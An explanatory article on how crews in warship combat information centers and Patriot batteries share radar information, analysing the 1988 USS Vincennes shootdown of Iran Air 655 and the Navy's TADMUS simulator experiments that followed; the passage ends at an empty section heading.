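# Team cognition in combat information centers and missile batteries

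## How crews share the work of reading a radar picture

Team cognition is the noticing, remembering and judging that people do as a group when no single member has all the facts. In air defense, the group is a roomful of officers and enlisted sailors in a warship's combat information center (CIC), or a few soldiers in a missile battery's control van. Radar picks up aircraft long before anyone can see them, and the crew has to work out what each one is and whether it is a threat, often within minutes. Crew members look at different screens and tell each other aloud what they see.

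Researchers and armed services took a close interest in how crews share the work of reading a radar picture because it has sometimes gone wrong. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people aboard in July 1988, Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024. To follow these cases, a reader needs to know who sits in the room, what each person can see and who is listening to whom.

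### What the Navy built the room for

The CIC came out of the Second World War. According to the U.S. Navy's *CIC [Combat Information Center] Yesterday and Today* (1945), a magazine article for newcomers, at first a radar officer stood over the set, marked a board on his knee and told the bridge what he had found. By the summer of 1945 the fleet had settled on something much larger. In the U.S. Navy's *CIC Manual* (1945), the fleet's headquarters defined the CIC as a space with radar, plotting and communications equipment and specially trained people to keep the captain, and any admiral aboard, informed of the location, identity and movement of nearby ships and aircraft. The manual divides the work into collecting, displaying, evaluating and passing on information, and adds the control of any weapons, aircraft or vessels that the captain delegated.

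The magazine's model light cruiser had 27 numbered stations in its combat information center (CIC). A radar operator read out bearings and ranges over a telephone circuit, a plotter marked them on a table, and "talkers" with headsets relayed reports to and from the lookouts, the captain and the guns. The evaluator, an officer with tactical experience, moved among them, judged what the information meant, and advised the captain over an intercom. On a cruiser this was usually the executive officer, the ship's second in command. The officer who ran the CIC knew the equipment but perhaps not much about fighting a ship. The U.S. Navy article mentions a carrier whose CIC officers had included a high school principal and a meat salesman.

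Even in 1945 the captain acted on a picture that reached him third or fourth hand. But one officer, the evaluator, had the sole job of combining the reports, and he could walk over to the radar and look. By 1988 computers did the work once done in pencil, and several people, most of them seated at consoles, shared the evaluator's job.

### One contact, from detection to decision

Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield 45 nautical miles from an Aegis cruiser, a ship whose radar, computers and missiles form a single system. If it flies straight at the ship at 360 knots, an ordinary speed for a climbing airliner, it will be overhead in seven and a half minutes, and the crew has to identify it well before then. The division of work described below is the one used aboard the Vincennes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team reconstructed it in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal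 Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

The radar detects the aircraft and the computer starts a track, a contact that it then follows. Within seconds the track has a number, normally four digits, that everyone uses to refer to it. An operator called an air tracker selects the track on his console ("hooks" it, in Navy usage) and enters a first label. Under a standing rule in the Persian Gulf that summer, any track that began in Iran was labeled "unknown assumed enemy". The radar could not improve on this label, since the ship's radar operators had no way to tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the investigation that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

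Ships in a group exchange tracks over a radio data link, and two ships may give the same aircraft different track numbers. When the computers recognize the duplicate, they drop one of the numbers. An operator can therefore find that the contact he has been following has a different number, while a colleague still says the old one aloud.

The next step is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which an aircraft's transponder replies with a coded mode and number. Military aircraft use Mode II, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply alone doesn't show which kind of aircraft sent it. The Vincennes sent these queries automatically once a minute, and the computer attached each reply to a track. The identification supervisor, an enlisted operator, could also send his own queries from a separate control box, but the computer did not match those replies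 to aircraft. The box received replies from a chosen stretch of sky, called its range gate, which did not follow the hooked track. Unless the supervisor moved the gate by hand, it stayed where he had first put it and could pick up a reply from another aircraft there.

The supervisor now has to identify the contact. He can compare the replies with an airline timetable and the known air routes. Elsewhere in the ship, specialists listen for radar emissions that might come from a fighter, and two operators call the aircraft on the military and international distress frequencies to ask its intentions. Even together, these checks may not identify the aircraft. A fighter can fly with its radar off, and an airline pilot busy with a climb may not be listening to the distress frequency.

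The supervisor announces his conclusions on a voice net, a circuit that several watchstanders share. The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator who manages the tracks and the data links, relays them to other ships. The ship air-warfare coordinator, an officer, runs the air-defense operators and is best placed to check their reports. The force air-warfare coordinator directs air defense for the whole group of ships under the call sign "GW". On the Vincennes, he sat immediately to the captain's left, told him what the contact was and recommended what to do.

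Under the ship's standing orders, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who fights the ship on the captain's behalf, could release weapons. Captain Will Rogers had also split the work between his two senior assistants, giving the surface battle to the tactical action officer and the air battle to "GW". Most of what the captain knew about an aircraft therefore came to him through that one officer.

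### Screens and headsets on the Aegis ships of 1988

The large screen display hung in front of the captain and his senior officers. Its four flat panels, each 42 inches square, showed a map with symbols for ships and aircraft. Each panel could have its own scale, from 8 nautical miles up to 2,048. An operator could attach a tag of up to 24 characters to any track, and everyone facing the screen would read it. The display gave position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time.

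That gap matters because an aircraft's altitude is among the better clues to what its pilot intends. A climbing airliner and an attacker descending toward the ship can look the same on a flat map. Operators had to find the altitude on the console readout, a small text display at each operator's station. Once an operator had hooked a track, the readout gave its track number, identity, course, speed, altitude, bearing, range and IFF replies. A single altitude figure does not show a trend, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the figure, remember it and look again. The radar system controller, who ran the radar itself, said that his console had no altitude readout.

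To learn the altitude, an officer watching the large screen had to look down at his own readout with the right track hooked, or hear it from someone else. Rogers usually did not use his readout; he told investigators that his operators were better trained to read one. Crowe disliked the design. He wanted the vital data on the large screen, with some indication of "ascending" or "descending", so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays.

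Following the voice nets was also complicated, because a watchstander could listen to more than one at a time and speak on whichever he selected. The Vincennes had reserved internal net 15 for seven stations, including the captain, the tactical action officer and the tactical information coordinator. At least one air tracker reported on net 12. "GW" followed the talk inside the ship and was also its main voice on the radio net to the task force commander. The tactical information coordinator worked both an internal net and one that connected him with other ships. The tactical action officer was supposed to monitor the internal nets while directing the guns.

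Separate voice circuits let people in one room stay in touch with dozens of others. But two officers sitting side by side may have heard different things in the last half minute, and neither can easily tell what the other has missed. Spoken messages don't appear on the screen, so anyone who was listening to another circuit has to ask for a repeat or do without.

### The Patriot crew and its battalion

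A Patriot battery does similar work on land with far fewer people. It has a radar, launchers and a control van, and only the van is crewed during an engagement. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a class presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the two main jobs based on a newspaper interview. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage. The tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile.

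The crew can query an aircraft by IFF, call up its flight history and take information from outside sources such as radar aircraft, if those are working. In semi-automatic mode the computer proposes an engagement and waits for the crew to respond, while in automatic mode it engages without waiting. The automatic mode exists because time is short. Bertuccelli puts the flight of one short-range Iraqi missile at three to four minutes and allows between 10 and 60 seconds of that for checking and identifying the target.

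The battalion control center, a second van with its own crew, coordinates several batteries. It exchanges tracks, identifications and commands with them over a data link, and the crews can also talk over a voice link. Under centralized control, a battery needs the battalion's order before it engages an aircraft. Under decentralized control, the battery may engage within its rules, and the battalion stops any engagement it disagrees with. The data link can show that a track is labeled hostile, but if the officer in the battery doubts that label or knows that it rests on very little, he has to say so by voice.

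A missile battery's van holds two people, an officer and an assistant, so it is much less crowded than a ship's CIC. But both work from the same radar and computer, so if they agree that a symbol is hostile, they may only be agreeing about what the screen shows.

### Five terms for what passes between people

Identifying an airliner is a simple example of team cognition. One operator has the timetable, another has the Mode III reply, and a third can see that the aircraft is climbing. The crew knows that this is probably a scheduled flight only if someone combines these three pieces of information.

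A shared mental model is the overlapping knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other's jobs that lets team members anticipate one another. For example, an operator who knows that the captain's big screen doesn't show altitude will report that an aircraft is climbing without waiting to be asked.

Backup means noticing that a teammate has made an error or is overloaded, then correcting the error or helping. For example, a second operator hears "descending" on the net, sees the altitude rising on his own readout and says so. If he keeps saying it until someone with authority answers, the Navy calls it "forceful backup".

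In closed-loop communication, the sender addresses a message to a particular person, the receiver repeats it back, and the sender confirms it. For example, the air-warfare coordinator tells the identification supervisor by name to query a track again, the supervisor repeats the track number, and the coordinator says "correct". The coordinator catches a wrong number when the supervisor repeats it. When someone speaks to the whole net without naming a receiver, nobody repeats the message back, so the speaker cannot know who took it in.

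Under command by negation, subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander overrules them. For example, the air-warfare coordinator orders a radio warning to an approaching aircraft, the captain hears the order and says nothing, and the warning goes out. This saves time, but the captain's silence counts as consent even when he was listening to something else. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, noted in his review that Rogers led this way and that it made Rogers depend even more on what "GW" told him.

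### How one observation becomes several

Suppose an operator gets a single military IFF reply and says "possible fighter, one reply". A colleague relays this to another net as "fighter". A third person types that word into the aircraft's tag on the large screen, which is limited to 24 characters and has no room for who said it or how sure they were. The captain then hears "fighter" from his adviser, reads it on the display and hears it again when a radio operator calls the aircraft. All three reports come from the same IFF reply, so the second and third give him no new evidence.

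Matching reports are weaker evidence when some observers are repeating others. If three observers are each wrong one time in ten and look independently, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If two of them repeat the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten, although the reports sound the same to the captain. The Vincennes investigators faced this problem with the report that the airliner was descending. Three other watchstanders supported the man who made it, but in Crowe's words "it is not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently."

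In his endorsement for the U.S. Department of Defense, Crowe rejected the idea that everyone should check everything. He wrote that watch teams function as units and that nobody in the heat of battle can double-check every item that comes in. He was right about that, because a crew exists so that the captain does not have to read every console himself. But a few reports can change the decision to fire, and someone other than the person who made the report needs the time, the right readout and the authority to check those again.

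## July 1988: track numbers, a crowded voice circuit and the reports of descent

The crew of the Vincennes most needed to double-check the reports of the aircraft's altitude. Iran Air Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time on 3 July 1988 from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield used by both airliners and fighters, and climbed steadily toward its assigned altitude of 14,000 feet. The cruiser was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter after a stray military reply to an identification query. When Captain Rogers fired, seven minutes after the airliner took off, several people in the CIC believed it was diving at them. In his endorsement for the U.S. Department of Defense, Admiral Crowe called this belief "by far the most puzzling mistake" of the day.

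The aircraft was clearly climbing. The ship's data tapes recorded its altitude from both the radar and the aircraft's own transponder, and both measures rose steadily. In the last seconds before the missile struck, the transponder gave 12,900 feet and the radar about 13,500. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, was also tracking the aircraft, and several of its crew remembered a climb to 10,000 or 11,000 feet.

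What people said about the altitude is much harder to establish. The Vincennes had a 19-channel voice recorder, but the U.S. Department of Defense report does not list internal nets 12, 15 and 16 among the recorder's circuits. The only record of the false reports of descent is the testimony of people who made or heard them, given 10 to 16 days later.

### Net 15 and its extra users

Seven stations, most of them coordinators', were assigned to internal net 15. On 3 July, the identification supervisor, the radar system controller, the electronic-warfare supervisor and the officer who wrote situation reports were also using it or its alternate, net 16, as were various others who had "punched" into it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the circuit was heavily used and it was difficult to get information across.

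The circuit also degraded, and the crew had to shift between net 15 and net 16 during the action. Anyone slow to switch could have missed what his colleagues said in the meantime. Rear Admiral Fogarty recommended that the Navy find the cause and mentioned "loading", so the extra users may have weakened the circuit as well as crowding it.

Operators knew the standard call-ups for addressing a message but did not always use them. Without call-ups, a listener on a busy net may not know whether he is hearing a second observer or the first one again, or which aircraft the speaker means. The air tracker, who also read out warnings on the military distress frequency, testified that he announced a decrease in altitude on net 12 without giving a track number. By his account, the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator also noticed the decrease and said so. The operator who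 read the warnings on the international distress frequency did not recall hearing any such report on net 12.

The tactical information coordinator made the most persistent reports. He feared that the captain and his advisers, busy with the boats, were "forgetting about the guy coming in", and he took "every open spot" on net 15 to remind them. General Crist wrote in his review that the coordinator was reportedly yelling toward the end.

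He meant this as backup for overloaded colleagues. But each time he spoke, he left fewer openings on net 15 for anyone with a different reading of the altitude to report it.

### What the altitude did between 16 miles and 12

The ship's computer tracked the airliner at 11,230 feet when it was 16 nautical miles away and at 12,370 feet by 12 miles. The aircraft had therefore climbed 1,140 feet in four miles, or about 285 feet per mile.

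Crist's summary of the coordinator's reports was that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile and speeding up. If it had descended at that rate from 16 miles, it would have been at about 7,200 feet by 12 miles, more than 5,000 feet below its actual altitude. The radar system controller reported hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet by the time it was 12 miles away.

The coordinator himself testified to a smaller and later descent. He remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, which was nearly right, and no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles. After that he gave its range and altitude every mile. He recalled that when the missiles were launched, the aircraft was 10 miles away at 10,000 feet and descending, but the system showed it at 12,950 feet.

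The coordinator's timing is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, when the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away. If the coordinator saw no change until 11 miles, he first reported a descent at about that moment or just after, too late to affect the decision. But Rogers listed a reported decrease in altitude among his reasons for firing, and "GW" remembered hearing continuous reports of it. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes on net 15 were correct until about 10:23:45. Crowe put the first false report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The coordinator probably began reporting a descent earlier than he recalled, unless the captain first heard of it from someone else.

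Fogarty offered a simple explanation, which he called "entirely possible". The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have swapped range and altitude when he read his console. This fits the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet when it was 11 miles away. Anyone who took the next ranges, ten and nine miles, for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile.

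This explanation requires only a tired man, a noisy circuit and two numbers that happened to match, but it has two weaknesses. The coordinator himself remembered a declining altitude, which a misunderstanding among his listeners would not explain, so he would have to have misread his own console. The explanation also doesn't account for the witnesses who remembered a descent at 20 miles or more, when the range and altitude numbers were very different.

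### Recorded and remembered figures

The tapes make it possible to compare the data the system held with what the watchstanders later recalled. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship, altitudes in feet and speeds in knots.

| Watchstander | Moment | Altitude recalled | Altitude recorded | Speed recalled | Speed recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GW" | 38–40 miles | 9,800 | between 2,500 and 6,160 | none given | about 303–316 |
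| Air tracker | 25 miles | 12,000 | 8,400 | none given | about 355 |
| Combat systems coordinator | 22 miles | 10,300 | 9,200 | none given | about 360 |
| International distress operator | last warning, about 15 miles | 7,800 | about 11,000 | 450 | 371–382 |
| Air controller supervisor | 15 miles | 7,700 | 11,000 | none given | 371–382 |
| Identification supervisor | during the engagement | 7,800, descending | 12,000, climbing | 445 | 380 |
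| Ship air-warfare coordinator | during the engagement | 6,000–7,000 | 12,370–12,950 | none given | 380–385 |
| Tactical information coordinator | launch, 10 miles | 10,000, declining | 12,950 | "increasing" | 385 |
| Air tracker | 10 miles | 7,800 | 12,950 | none given | 385 |
| Missile system supervisor | missile impact | 7,000 | 13,500 | none given | 383 |

The remembered altitudes are too high early on and too low later. The air tracker's two figures imply that the aircraft lost 4,200 feet over 15 miles, while it actually gained 4,550. More than half of this discrepancy comes from his later figure, but a good part comes from the earlier one, because he remembered 12,000 feet when the aircraft had reached only 8,400.

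The witnesses also disagreed about when the descent began. The air tracker put it between 25 and 20 miles and the missile system supervisor at 20. The air controller supervisor remembered an altitude of 9,000 feet at 20 miles and 7,700 at 15, and the tactical information coordinator saw no descent until after 11 miles. If they had all been reading the altitude of the same descending aircraft from their consoles, their accounts should agree more closely.

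Two of them, the air tracker and the international distress operator, had announced the climb themselves in warnings on the military and international distress frequencies. In the recordings, they give the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, as it came in from 40 miles to 20. Both later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The air tracker also recalled giving speeds about 100 knots lower than his colleague's, but on the tapes their figures never differ by more than about 13 knots.

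Some of these memories may be of real readings from a later moment. After the first missile struck at 10:24:43, the radar kept tracking the wreck as it fell, measuring its altitude at 10,500 feet after 21 seconds, 8,300 after 31 and 6,500 after 41. The wreck therefore passed 7,800 feet a little over half a minute after the hit. Fogarty attributed the air controller supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet at six miles to the radar readings during this fall.

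The same may be true of the air tracker. He had switched his console to another aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, and he returned to the airliner at about the time the missile reached it. The next altitudes on his readout would have fallen very quickly. He said he had not been able to get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. A reading taken after the hit would explain why he was so sure of the number, but it cannot explain what anyone said before Rogers turned the key.

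### Track number 4474

Alternatively, someone may have looked up the right number and got the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first reported the airliner over the data link as track 4474. About a minute later the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks as one contact, kept 4131 and sent a message dropping 4474. The airliner was then about 44 miles away. The tactical information coordinator remembered the change happening somewhere beyond 30 miles.

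About three minutes later, a British warship some 150 miles from the scene reused the old number. HMS Manchester joined the data link at 10:21 and transmitted track 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles southeast of the Vincennes. In the next minute, an operator at a Vincennes console labeled FC-1 selected 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Forty seconds later the number disappeared from the ship's system.

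An operator still using the old number could enter 4474, read the altitude and speed of the friendly aircraft, and announce them on a net where everyone was thinking about the contact from Bandar Abbas. If he didn't give a track number, nobody would have reason to suspect a mistake. *The Vicennes incident* (the misspelling is in its archive listing), an article written more than five years after the shootdown, uses data from Fogarty's investigation to explore this kind of transposition as one possible explanation for the confusion over the airliner's flight path.

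The reported speeds are the best evidence for the track-number explanation. The identification supervisor recalled 445 knots and the international distress operator 450, and the Vincennes's own message that evening gave 445. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, and its recorded speed never exceeded 385 up to the missile strike. The aircraft that had inherited the airliner's track number was flying at 448 knots, close to the reported speeds. The theory that the coordinator mixed up range and altitude does not explain these speeds.

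It falls well short of proof. The timeline shows only that one console selected 4474, and nothing in it connects that console's operator to a spoken report. The speed isn't distinctive, since an Airbus of this type normally cruises at 450 to 460 knots, and someone guessing a jet's speed could easily arrive at 445. The two men who remembered the figure had been through the same fight on the same ship, so one may have got it from the other.

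The timeline records an altitude for 4474 but no rate of descent, so nobody can say whether the operator at FC-1 would have seen the altitude falling. If the strike aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile at 448 knots, it lost about 620 feet in those five seconds, which an alert operator could have noticed. At 300 feet per mile it lost less than 200 feet, and in level flight it lost none.

The order of events weakens the case that track 4474 was the source of what the coordinator said. An operator selected the track during the minute that began at 10:22, and the system dropped it 40 seconds later, so it was gone by about 10:23:45 at the latest. Fogarty estimated that the altitudes on net 15 first went wrong at about that time. The coordinator could hardly have been reading 4474 as he counted down the last miles. The confusion fits better with the air tracker's earlier report on net 12. By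 the air tracker's account, he made that report when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away, and it named no track.

The mix-up could have started with the captain only if he had asked about the aircraft by its old number, 4474. The timeline does not show Rogers asking about it or anyone else saying the number aloud. But investigators could not extract data from the display system that Rogers, "GW" and the tactical action officer used, so they could not have detected a five-second look at 4474 from one of those consoles.

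Fogarty considered the data link and concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur", because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131 while the ship was following the airliner. That is correct about 4131, but the number that moved from one aircraft to another was 4474, and the trouble would have come from a person who kept using it for the first aircraft after the computers had stopped.

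### The medical team and "scenario fulfillment"

The official explanation for the reports of descent concerns the tactical information coordinator's state of mind. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Ann Dotterway observed that recent studies of the incident had focused on how stress affects decisions. This interest in psychology began with the investigation. Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed.

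Fogarty drew heavily on their conclusions. In his account, the coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. The coordinator expected the supposed fighter to descend and attack because it was heading for the ship and ignoring every warning, and he unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that expectation. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". Crist, quoting the medical experts' analysis, wrote that "the mind may reject incongruent data" in favor of a consistent picture.

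Conditions in the CIC were bad. A shell had jammed in the forward gun, and the tactical action officer put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots to keep the after gun trained on the boats. As the gun continued to fire, books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles, and the lights in the large screen displays flickered.

The tactical information coordinator saw the ship air-warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak. According to Fogarty, this led him to take on a leading role, and everyone accepted his reports. So an enlisted man whose job was to manage tracks became the main source of reports on what the aircraft was doing. This social part of the explanation is easier to accept than the rest because it depends on who listened to whom, not on what the tactical information coordinator saw.

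The account of distorted perception is harder to test. The medical team had no measurements of stress during the seven minutes and had to work backward from a known mistake. The account also needs an explanation for why the coordinator's perception failed only in the last half minute, since he had already believed the aircraft was an F-14 for more than three minutes while the altitudes on net 15 stayed correct.

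A reasonable reply is that the reports went wrong as the aircraft came within about 13 miles, the maximum range at which an Iranian fighter could launch a Maverick missile, and fear may have risen sharply at that point. Even so, expectation alone predicts only that people will see some sort of descent, not that they will see a speed of 445 knots. Fogarty wrote that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

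### How far one voice could carry

Whatever caused the first false report of descent, the other witnesses may have heard about it rather than misread their own consoles. This is clearest for the radar system controller, whose console had no altitude readout, so he could only have heard about the drop he reported. The man who wrote the situation reports also remembered hearing that the altitude was descending. Neither man's account independently corroborates what he heard.

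The figure of 7,800 feet spread the same way. One witness recalled hearing it after the missiles had been launched. By 8 p.m. local time the Vincennes had reported it in a message, along with a descent and a speed of 445 knots. Investigators held their first interviews aboard the ships three days later, and the formal hearing opened a week after that. By then a crew member could have seen the number on a console, heard it from a colleague or read it in the written account, and might not have known which.

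A wrong identification code suggests how easily this could happen. The airliner's transponder sent Mode III code 6760 throughout the flight, and the ship's system never held any other code for it. Yet the identification supervisor and the air controller supervisor both remembered 6675, and the evening message also gave 6675. Two people are unlikely to arrive independently at the same wrong four-digit code, so a shared source is more likely than imperfect recall, which was Fogarty's explanation. That source could have been a report during the action as easily as a conversation after it.

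The crew of the Sides offers a rough comparison. They heard the Vincennes announce an F-14 over the radio but were not on its internal nets. Their captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat to his ship. The Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying toward it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of copying from those of stress. But it does show that people who had heard the aircraft called an F-14 could still read its climb correctly from their own equipment.

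Copying explains how a report spreads but not how it begins. The swapped range and altitude would explain the coordinator's countdown, and the reused track number might explain the speed and an earlier remark on net 12. Both could have happened within two minutes of each other, and a listener on a crowded circuit would have taken them for two people confirming the same dive.

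## The 1990s: experiments on stress, rank and what a team hears

The investigators had no recording of the Vincennes's internal nets, so they could not compare these explanations with what the crew said. In the early 1990s, Navy researchers built a mock CIC where they could record every circuit and send the same ambiguous aircraft toward one crew after another. Psychologists also ran simpler experiments on whether stress changes how much people take account of someone senior or junior to them.

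### TADMUS and its first scenario

The mock CIC was part of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a program that the Office of Naval Technology planned in 1990 and funded. A laboratory in San Diego worked mainly on decisions and displays, and another in Orlando worked on stress and training. Joan Johnston, a psychologist who worked on the program, traces it to the Vincennes, according to Arcadia Cognerati's podcast summary *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston*. By "stress" she means too much information, too little time and a demand for high performance.

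In one of the program's early papers, *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, Hutchins and Duffy (1992) suggest that the ship's operators may have shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits existing beliefs. They planned to test whether experienced Navy crews show the same bias in a simulator.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) contained the first experimental design. Riffenburgh complained that people misunderstood the purpose, which was to help crews decide well in stressful situations, not to make the situations less stressful. He was interested in small conflicts, where airliners and neutral ships mix with possible attackers and the rules for opening fire are hard to apply.

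In his first scenario, the crew's cruiser is escorting the USS La Salle in the Persian Gulf. An aircraft appears from behind Iran's mountains at 8,000 feet and flies an erratic course that will take it within about five nautical miles of the La Salle. It ignores radio challenges. Then the crew picks up a distress call from a pilot who claims to be an Iraqi escaping from internment in Iran. At 32 miles the aircraft has descended to 5,000 feet and is flying toward the La Salle at 400 knots, which leaves less than five minutes. Either a real defector or an attacker with a good cover story might fly this way.

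Riffenburgh credits the scenario script to a Will Rogers of the Orincon Corporation in San Diego. He does not say whether this was the former captain of the Vincennes.

### Six consoles and a recording of every circuit

Engineers adapted the simulator from a submarine-hunting trainer that ran on ordinary personal computers. Hutchins and Duffy list six linked consoles. The captain and the tactical action officer sat at the front, each with a console and a large screen. The air-warfare coordinator and the tactical information coordinator came next in the chain of command, followed by the identification supervisor and the electronic-warfare supervisor, who watched for radar emissions. As on the real ship, an operator had to hook a track to read its altitude.

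The simulator left out the operators, the lowest of the four levels on an Aegis cruiser. On the Vincennes, that level included the air tracker who said on net 12 that the altitude was falling. So the researchers could study how a report moved among supervisors and officers, but not how it first reached them from an operator.

The voice circuits were more realistic. All six people shared an internal net, and the four below the command level also had a net for reporting sensor data and identifications. The captain and the tactical action officer could speak to higher command. The tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor issued warnings on the distress frequencies, so two of the people who knew most about a contact were also busy talking to it. Each person could listen to two channels at once. The researchers recorded each channel separately and could add background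 noise. Role players voiced admirals, foreign pilots and others outside the room.

The researchers varied workload by changing how many contacts the crew had to follow and how many of them mattered. They varied ambiguity by making the contacts' identity and intent, and the rules of engagement, uncertain. The Persian Gulf often had 120 to 180 background contacts at a time, and the simulator could run 150 moving ships and aircraft.

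None of the scenarios had a clear ending. A crew might fire and never learn what it had hit, or the aircraft might fly away, as most do in real life. This stopped crews from working out how the scenarios were designed, but it also meant the researchers couldn't grade a decision by its outcome.

Riffenburgh's answer was to have experienced officers assign points in advance to each possible reading of the situation. In his illustration, the best reading at a decision point is worth 10 points and a very bad one is worth −20. A crew that chose the best reading at two of three decision points and the very bad one at the third would score 0 out of a possible 30. He noted that the officers' choices represented what trained people typically do, not what was right.

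He also wrote that nobody had published a way to measure each member's contribution to a team decision, so the study would have to score the team as a single decision maker. The researchers could tell from such a score that a crew had misjudged an aircraft, but they needed the tapes to learn whether the identification supervisor had the right answer and nobody acted on it.

### Errors in the first ten sessions

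Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, reported on ten pilot sessions. Each team ran three scenarios while an expert observer noted mistakes, much as the Navy does when it trains crews. The separate entries add up to 147 errors, or about five per run, although the printed total is 148.

| Error noted by the observers | All scenarios | In scenario D alone |
|---|---|---|
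| Lost the tactical picture | 33 | 18 |
| Did not act on communications within the team | 21 | 3 |
| Slow to detect and respond to a contact of interest | 15 | 0 |
| Slow to take a contact of interest under close control | 12 | 2 |
| Did not inform higher authority | 11 | 1 |
| Did not use chaff, decoys or similar defenses | 11 | 3 |
| Slow to issue standard warnings | 10 | 2 |
| Did not take the response the rules called for | 9 | 3 |
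| Did not clear clutter from the display | 7 | 1 |
| Did not verify a reported track | 6 | 0 |
| Did not use reported sensor information | 5 | 1 |
| Did not acknowledge or act on an intelligence message | 3 | 1 |
| Issued warnings too early | 2 | 0 |
| Issued the wrong level of warning | 2 | 0 |

Losing the tactical picture was the most common error only because of scenario D, which accounted for more than half of those cases. In the other scenarios combined, the most common error was failing to act on something a teammate had said, with 18 cases against 15 for a lost picture. If unused sensor reports and intelligence messages are included, the crew had the information and did nothing with it in 29 of the 147 errors.

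The observers noted only six cases in which a crew failed to verify a reported track, but they may have missed others. An observer easily notices when a report gets no answer, but may have nothing to write down when a crew accepts a correct report without checking it, because nothing goes wrong.

The researchers also found, in word-for-word transcripts, that crews confused one aircraft with another. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one the crew had declared hostile, both when passing information and when ordering action against the threat. Others referred to an aircraft without giving a track number or bearing. In another case, the crew identified an aircraft as harmless, but nobody told the person issuing warnings to stop.

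These slips make the theory about track 4474 more plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone on the Vincennes used the old number. They show that a crew can mix up two track numbers several times in half an evening, even with no guns firing and no computer reassigning the numbers.

The error counts warrant some caution because the crews had only about an hour of training on the equipment. Hutchins and Kowalski saw signs that teams improved from one scenario to the next, and they blamed some errors on the artificial setting. The observers were also limited in what they could count as errors because there were no right answers. Turning the ship was a good way to find out whether an aircraft was following it, but only one team tried it, and the researchers did not think they could fairly mark the others down.

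### A display for the captain and the tactical action officer

The San Diego researchers used these errors to design a new display. They wanted it to show the captain and the tactical action officer the key data on a contact, along with the evidence for and against a judgment about it. The regular Aegis display showed every contact in the area, but the new one would hide the background traffic, prompt the officers when each expected step was due, and remind them about chaff and decoys if they had asked for this. Hiding traffic carries a risk, because an aircraft that the computer wrongly classifies as background will be missing from the screen the captain relies on.

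The other four crew members kept their old screens. If the identification supervisor had information that was not in the computer, he still had to say it aloud, and someone had to listen.

During the pilot sessions, some of the people in the four support positions passed information late or left out required parts of a report. Hutchins and Kowalski had examples of this hurting captains and tactical action officers who knew their jobs well. Support teams also varied greatly in quality. To compare pairs of officers fairly, Hutchins and Kowalski proposed filling the support positions with trained confederates.

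That was sensible for testing a display, but it removed most of the late, garbled and unanswered reports from the experiment. A good result would therefore show that two officers decided better when their support team behaved predictably, but not that a whole crew had become better at listening to its members.

Published claims for the display are positive but vague. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999) wrote that the display and the program's training methods each improved performance under stress. They cited earlier tests of the display on the captain and the tactical action officer, but gave no figures for how much it changed their decisions or communication.

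Their own experiment used full six-person teams. Eight teams would use the ordinary simulator, and eight would use the new display and also receive training in decision making and teamwork. The researchers planned to measure how accurately and quickly each team handled a threat, and to rate how well its members exchanged information and supported each other. Four teams had taken part by the time the researchers described the plan.

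Even a large difference between the two groups would have been hard to interpret. The second group had the display, the training and an extra day with the researchers, so any of these could have helped. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to try out the procedure. The raters also had trouble agreeing on how to score the teams, so the researchers rewrote the scoring form and retrained the raters.

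All the participants were experienced officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, which makes them more realistic subjects than college students. But they were classmates, and the researchers assigned the role of captain to one of the two people with the most CIC experience. Anyone who corrected him during the exercise didn't have to serve under him afterward.

### Lieutenant Webster and Seaman Webster

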